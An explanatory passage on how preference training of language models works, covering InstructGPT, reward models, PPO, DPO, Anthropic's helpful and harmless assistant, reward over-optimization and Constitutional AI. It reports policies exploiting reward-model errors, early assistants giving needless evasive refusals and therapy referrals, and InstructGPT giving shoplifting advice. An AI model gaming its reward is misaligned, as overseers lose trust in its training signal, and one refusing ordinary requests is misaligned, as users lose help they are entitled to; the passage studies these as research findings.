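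Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first ones themselves. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the contractors' replies and offered it to customers in an online test area, with a notice that it might use their prompts for training. Most of the later prompts came from this test area. The researchers accepted at most 200 prompts per customer, removed personal information from the training data, and used different customers' prompts for training and testing.

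| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Contractors 11,295, customers 1,430 | A good reply to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Contractors 6,623, customers 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 31,144 | Customers only | Nothing |

Of the customer prompts for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

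In the first stage, the researchers trained the model for 16 passes through the contractors' demonstrations. After the first pass, it began to get worse at predicting exactly what contractors had written in replies it had not seen, but further passes improved people's ratings of its output.

### The reward model

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. OpenAI built it from a GPT-3 network with 6 billion parameters by replacing the layer that produces token probabilities. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so contractors could supply many comparisons at once. The training loss is

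$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the contractor ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other one. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, scores them $r_\theta(x, y_w)$ and $r_\theta(x, y_l)$. $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and $K$ is the number of responses in a ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2}$, stops long rankings from dominating the loss.

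Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a contractor prefers the first is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If the contractor prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor prefers the other response, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores by a larger amount.

The loss depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the comparison as well as any other pair that differs by 1. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the replies written by contractors averaged zero.

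Pairs from the same ranking share responses. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and treated each one as a separate example, a response from a ranking of nine could appear in eight updates, and the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all pairs from the same prompt in one update. They also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but training was less stable and the later stage would have needed much more computation.

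### The objective and the KL penalty

In the third stage, the model receives a customer's prompt, writes a response and gets a score for it from the reward model. No person judges these responses. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\phi$, to maximize

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\ell(x,y)\,\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big], \qquad \ell(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

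The first average is over customers' prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that the model writes. The model in training gives a response the probability $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$, and the supervised model it started as, which stays fixed, gives it $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of their ratio is $\ell(x,y)$. The coefficient $\beta$, 0.02 in InstructGPT, sets how much the model is penalized for moving away from that starting point. In the last average, $z$ is a piece of GPT-3's original pretraining text, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls how much weight the objective gives to predicting such text well.

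Suppose a response has a score of 1.5 and the logarithm of the probability ratio is 10. The deduction is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.3. A response with a score of 1.4 and an unchanged probability would therefore get a higher reward. A log ratio of 10 means that the response has become about 22,000 times as probable, but in a response of 100 tokens, each token would need to become only about 10.5% more probable on average.

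Researchers call the deduction a KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the model's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty encourages the model to keep producing varied outputs and keeps those outputs similar to the ones on which the reward model was trained. Without it, training can exploit the reward model's errors and raise the score while the real quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

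Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, and asked people to rate the results. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### How PPO limits each update

Responses are expensive to generate, so it is tempting to make several updates with the same batch. But the batch shows how the policy behaved before those updates, and the more the policy changes, the less reliable the batch becomes as a guide. PPO removes the incentive to make large changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wrote its main objective as

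$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

For a language model, the action $a_t$ is the next token and $s_t$ is the prompt with the text so far. The policy's parameters are $\theta$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. For InstructGPT, the expectation came from a separate value network, which started as a copy of the reward model and learned to predict the reward. Clipping replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit, and OpenAI set $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

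Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped value is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Clipping the ratio to 1.2 gives 2.4. The objective uses the smaller value, so raising the probability further would not increase it. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.05, the unclipped value would be 1 and the clipped value would be 1.6. The objective would use 1, so training could still raise the probability again.

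Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The average was negative because PPO without clipping scored far below a random policy on one task.

InstructGPT generated 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512. The researchers divided each batch into eight groups of 64 and updated the model once per group. Clipping limits how much the model changes within one batch, but the changes can still add up over 500 batches. The KL penalty limits the total change because it always compares the model with the supervised model it started from.

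### What people preferred, and what improved

To evaluate the models, contractors compared their outputs on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points).

Customers had written those prompts for InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Two of them had each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and they used the better one. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. Second, they used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar.

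The smaller model won despite scoring lower on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue. With a few worked examples, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters scored 56%, and the large GPT-3 scored 79%. But the larger model's knowledge is of little use to a customer who asks for a shopping list and gets baking instructions.

Contractors also checked for invented facts in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where a response should use only information from the prompt. They found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's.

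InstructGPT followed instructions more closely than GPT-3, which made its language more polite or more offensive depending on the request. When researchers asked for a respectful continuation of a text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When they asked for biased and offensive text, the large InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.400, against 0.285 for GPT-3.

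To test for social bias, the researchers measured how evenly a model divided its probability between two sentences that differed in a detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she". InstructGPT divided it no more evenly than GPT-3, and less evenly when asked to be respectful.

InstructGPT also made some odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the first mistake occurred because the training data had too few questions with false premises. They traced the excessive caution in the second answer partly to their own instructions, which told contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty.

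### The contribution of each stage

Supervised fine-tuning alone was a large improvement. Contractors preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. They preferred the final InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

In automatic scoring of the 175-billion-parameter models, almost all the reduction in toxicity under a respectful instruction came from the supervised stage, which lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.199. The final model scored 0.196. When asked for offensive text, the model became more toxic than GPT-3 only after reinforcement learning; the supervised model scored 0.256, slightly less than GPT-3.

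By contrast, reinforcement learning contributed more than supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With questions in a plain question-and-answer format, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from GPT-3's 28% to 52%, but many of the additional true answers were uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25% to 27% with supervised fine-tuning, then to 69% after reinforcement learning.

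This result partly supports the idea that scores on a model's own answers can teach it when to hold back, although the contractors had no special knowledge of which answers were true. Another set of instructions for the same test told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. Under these instructions, only 49% of the final model's answers were both true and informative, since it often declined to answer.

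None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The final model benefited from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, while the researchers used those rankings for the supervised model only to choose which version to keep. The final model also started from a slightly different supervised model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. A fairer test would compare a model trained by PPO with one fine-tuned on the highest-ranked responses from the same data, a method similar to the one OpenAI used for its commercial model text-davinci-002.

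The choice of training data mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which attach written instructions to academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the supervised model, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, did slightly better than both. Academic collections mainly cover tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and factual questions. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

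### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, an effect that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The company worried that developers would avoid methods for making models follow people's intentions if those methods also made the models less capable.

The table shows results from Ouyang and colleagues for models with 175 billion parameters. Each model received a few worked examples, and higher scores are better. In SQuADv2, a model answers questions about a passage or recognises that the passage does not contain the answer. Questions in DROP can require counting or arithmetic. The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure similarity to a reference translation.

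| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO caused the largest losses, but supervised fine-tuning had already lowered three of the four scores. Any further training on a narrower set of tasks can have this effect, because nothing in the training preserves the skills that those tasks do not use.

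OpenAI addressed this with the last term of the objective, which also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning. The researchers used eight such examples for every response the model wrote. This roughly doubled the training time, but it recovered most of the lost performance without much effect on contractors' preferences. When given no worked examples, the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.

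The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler solution, a stronger KL penalty, on the smallest model. Raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value did not eliminate the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly affect how the model translates French or answers questions about a passage, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

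Even with old text mixed in, the smallest model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them when the researchers trained it for twice as long. The whole procedure still took much less compute than pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

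### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The contractors whose judgements trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. If they had chosen between two responses at random, they would have agreed half the time. If every comparison were equally difficult, this rate would mean that about 84% of contractors favoured one response in each and 16% the other.

Careful instruction does not remove such disagreement. For the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained their contractors closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room, because contractors in an earlier project had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points), so some of the disagreement must come from the task.

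Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors, who produced no training data and took no screening test, to check whether InstructGPT had learned only the first group's preferences. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in those four groups and 69.6% of choices by the fifth. They thus predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

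Both tests show that the results extend to similar people. The second group was hired through the same companies as the first, and neither group was typical of the public. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35.

OpenAI's researchers also influenced the standards by writing the contractors' instructions and deciding unclear cases, while customers determined which tasks came up. OpenAI had chosen most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. For the training data, contractors had to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT, trained under the earlier rule, usually complied with harmful requests. For example, it gave advice when someone asked how to steal from a shop without getting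 caught.

A single reward model also favours the majority's preference when people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a question and 30% prefer a long one, and the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking. The reward model's loss is lowest when the short answer scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the KL penalty would cancel that advantage only at a difference in log ratios of about 42, so reinforcement learning can push the model very far towards giving everyone the short answer. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that adapt to the preferences of different groups. They also noted that most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, which makes such disagreements hard to find in the data.

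### Direct preference optimization and later changes

RLHF with PPO needs four large networks during training: the policy, the fixed supervised model, the reward model and the value network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that needs only the first two. It starts from the same objective as InstructGPT, without the pretraining term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that would maximize this objective for a reward $r$:

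$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is impossible in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

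$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt. It disappears when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only such differences. The developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss that previously trained the reward model:

$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

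Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log ratio is 6 for the preferred response and −4 for the other. The difference multiplied by $\beta$ is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, which again gives a predicted preference of 73%. Training raises this number by making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The calculation looks like supervised learning, with pairs of responses in place of single examples. The basic form of the method doesn't require the model to write any responses during training.

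*Direct Preference Optimization* reported that its method, DPO, did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well DPO works on unfamiliar prompts compared with training that uses a separate reward model. A reward model can score new responses as the policy changes, while basic DPO learns only from pairs that people have already judged. The paper also left open whether over-optimization affects DPO, since one of its results showed a slight decline that might be an example.

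The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as an alternative to RLHF and notes that a poorly trained reward model can badly affect the policy. DPO avoids training a separate reward model, but it still depends on the quality of people's choices. It also keeps InstructGPT's pairwise comparisons, preference formula and comparison with a fixed reference model, and developers usually still begin with supervised fine-tuning.

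PPO remains a common starting point for new algorithms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipped objective and learned value network, then presents an alternative to clipping. GRPO, a related algorithm, drops the value network and compares several responses to the same prompt. For code and mathematics, developers have also replaced much human judgement with automatic checks, such as unit tests. These checks are of little help with stories or advice, so developers still need people's preferences there, or a model that imitates them.

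## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant and the limits of a learned reward

InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests. Anthropic wanted an assistant that would refuse them and still be useful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described the company's first attempt. Anthropic followed the same basic procedure as OpenAI, with human comparisons, a reward model and PPO, but collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness.

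Anthropic's researchers also skipped the written demonstrations. They started with a language model they had trained to behave as if its input always began with a few sample conversations with a polite, honest assistant.

### Two sets of conversations

Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn the interface showed two responses, and the worker chose one to continue the conversation. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any task that involved only text and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful, and picked the more harmful response.

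Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether the workers' judgments matched their own, and hoped that diverse data would make up for the looser control. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. Workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

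The researchers collected the data in three rounds, with better models each time.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), as ranked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | None |

In the last round, which took about five weeks, Anthropic trained a new reward model and a new assistant roughly every week. It gave each new assistant to the workers to collect comparisons between good responses, which were rare in the early data. To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equally large sets of helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from the starting model, and the other contained equal parts from all three rounds. Workers clearly preferred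 the assistant trained on the mixture.

Good responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of workers' choices between responses from the starting model, but only 67% of their choices in the last round.

### Elo scores and human writers

Anthropic ranked its models with Elo scores, which express the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A difference of 1 in the reward model's score equals about 174 Elo points, and people prefer a model with a 100-point Elo lead about 64% of the time.

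Workers preferred the assistants trained with reinforcement learning to the starting model, and preferred the ones trained on weekly feedback to those trained without it. An assistant trained only for helpfulness beat the helpful and harmless one when workers judged helpfulness alone, but it was much easier to get harmful responses from it.

The researchers also hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. For each of the writers' prompts, the researchers generated 17 responses from a model and used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. Workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's response to the writer's about 56% of the time, and the response of the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time.

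Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Many of the writers' prompts were easy, and few resembled requests from someone who needed real help. Some of the model's mistakes were also hard to spot, such as small errors in its account of the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss without a reference book. When workers miss an error, the reward model can't learn to penalize it.

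### Helpfulness against harmlessness

An early version of the assistant gave nearly the same exaggerated response to every sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, it recommended therapy or other professional help. Later versions still sometimes gave stock refusals.

Bai and colleagues blamed their way of collecting data. A model can score very well on harmlessness by recognising harmful requests and declining to answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. A better response would explain the objection and perhaps try to talk the person out of the plan. But in red-team conversations, workers always picked the worse response, and the conversation continued from there. The data therefore contained few thoughtful replies later in conversations, and the reward model learned mostly what to avoid.

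The researchers measured the conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse on the other than the 50% expected by chance. A model trained only on helpfulness data usually scored the more harmful answer higher, since the most detailed answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one.

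Mixing the data solved most of this problem, especially for large reward models, whose accuracy depended little on the exact proportions. When the researchers raised the weight of harmlessness errors in the loss tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models are probably better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, so they can apply a different standard to each. To make the assistant less evasive, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but this only partly worked.

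### Benchmarks by model size

OpenAI had found that PPO made InstructGPT worse on several academic tests. Anthropic found that the effect depended on model size. Bai and colleagues trained seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and story completion. Training on human feedback lowered the scores of the small models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on every test except the trivia test TriviaQA, and when it contained some, they did about as well as before.

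Size alone cannot explain the difference between the companies' results, because OpenAI measured its losses on a model with 175 billion parameters. The choice of tests matters more, since OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, and Anthropic tested neither. The small models' losses may also have occurred because nearly all the feedback was about responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on little text like theirs.

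The training could improve coding, a skill the feedback hardly covered. Anthropic applied it to models already fine-tuned on Python, and the larger ones then solved modestly more HumanEval problems. Adding a few sample conversations to the original coding model's prompt helped more. The training did not help with the weakness OpenAI had found in Codex, which wrote worse code when its prompt contained bugs.

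### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

During much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the assistant and its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much divergence.

A model with two possible responses shows why. Suppose it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. Raising the probability of the better response to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the average reward, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.020. Raising it to 0.7 doubles the gain to 0.2, while the divergence roughly quadruples to 0.082. For small changes in probability, the gain in reward is proportional to the change, and the divergence is proportional to the square of the change.

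Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the training stayed within this range of small changes. They speculated, but did not test, that training on the straight part of the curve might only make existing behaviour more frequent, and that new skills would appear as a departure from it. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought it might be unnecessary.

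### A second reward model as a check

Bai and colleagues checked for over-optimization by adapting the usual practice of holding back test data, because asking people to judge every version of the assistant would have been slow and expensive. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model as the reward for reinforcement learning and the other to score the results.

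The two reward models gave similar scores until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit errors in the reward model it was trained on. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

This check misses any error that both reward models share. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. The first was an admission of ignorance, and the second was detailed and well written but contained subtle inaccuracies. The reward models scored the second much higher, and a reward model trained on the other half of the data would probably have made the same mistake. Later versions of the assistant also had lower Elo scores, based on workers' choices, than the reward model predicted, although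 much of that gap arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem using a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

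In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The table uses the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

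| $d$ | KL divergence | Approximate number of samples | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 5$, where selection has brought no improvement. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who tracks only that score won't notice the decline. With these values, a developer who picks the best of 16 samples runs little risk of this decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it still held at 60,000.

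For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula fitted better, with coefficients of its own:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The same amount of divergence can therefore be safe with one method and harmful with another.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the loss. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for the other point. Such noise halves the benefit of optimization but can't make the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if the reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar responses. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well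 after longer answers have stopped being better. Gao and colleagues thought that such failures accounted for most of $\beta$.

The gold model only imitated human judgement, and it had the same architecture as the reward models it was used to test. The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but not any mistakes the large one makes about what people want.

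### Ways to limit over-optimization

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimize more, although Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

The KL penalty was less useful than its place in InstructGPT's objective suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it did not raise the true reward at a given divergence and only made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that a moderate penalty gave the best ratings, because stopping at the right time is valuable.

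Collecting fresh feedback looks more promising. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$, or about 1.4 with $\beta = 0.2$, $d = 5$ and four rounds. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. But it is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which workers preferred the assistant trained on data from all three rounds.

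Over-optimization also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model. The paper that introduced DPO left open whether it would, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

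More recent work asks how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

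$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by $K$ is the square-root relation again. Picking the truly best of 100 responses, for example, has a KL divergence of about 3.6, so the gain can be at most 2.7 standard deviations. The actual average is 2.5.

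The limit set by $M$ is new. Once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, more optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. As developers collect more data, they should therefore increase the distance the model may move from its starting point, but only very gradually.

To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable true reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a fit proportional to $M$. A fit proportional to $\log M$ did almost as well for that model, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor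 of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, without using human judgements or reinforcement learning. They also mention earlier research on two other partial remedies: combining several reward models, and lowering the reward when a reward model's estimate is uncertain.

### Constitutional AI

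In December 2022 Anthropic tried to get rid of the evasive refusals by replacing the workers' harmlessness choices with those of a language model. The model followed a list of written principles, which *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) called a constitution. The helpfulness data still came from human choices.

The first stage was supervised. An assistant trained only to be helpful responded to red-team prompts, and the researchers instructed it to criticise each response according to a principle and rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop, the same kind of request that InstructGPT had answered with advice. The assistant first gives practical tips, then in its first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The researchers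 fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from about 183,000 prompts, together with ordinary helpful responses.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. A separate language model receives both as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing the response a wise, ethical and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the training targets for the reward model, so an uncertain judgement counts for less than a confident one. The researchers added about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data and used it for reinforcement learning as before.

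In one variant, the judging model wrote out its reasoning before it chose. This improved its accuracy on test questions but pushed the probability it gave each answer close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The new assistants were almost never evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request. One likely reason is that the first-stage revisions were rarely evasive, so reinforcement learning began with a model that already engaged with difficult questions.

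The comparison gave the new method an advantage, however. Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, but the older assistant had learned from choices made without that instruction, many of which probably rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might also have fixed much of the problem. The experiment still shows that a model's judgements can replace tens of thousands of human labels about harm.

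Using more principles did not improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, though the researchers found it made the responses more varied. The model's criticisms of its own responses were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote a response without criticising it first.

AI feedback did not prevent over-optimization, because the reward still came from a learned model. After too much training, the assistants became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, which seemed to help. With human feedback, a similar change would have required new instructions for the workers and a new round of data collection.

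## What preference training did to ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a GPT-3.5 model trained much like InstructGPT, but on conversations. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted to the same format. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then used the reward model to train the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

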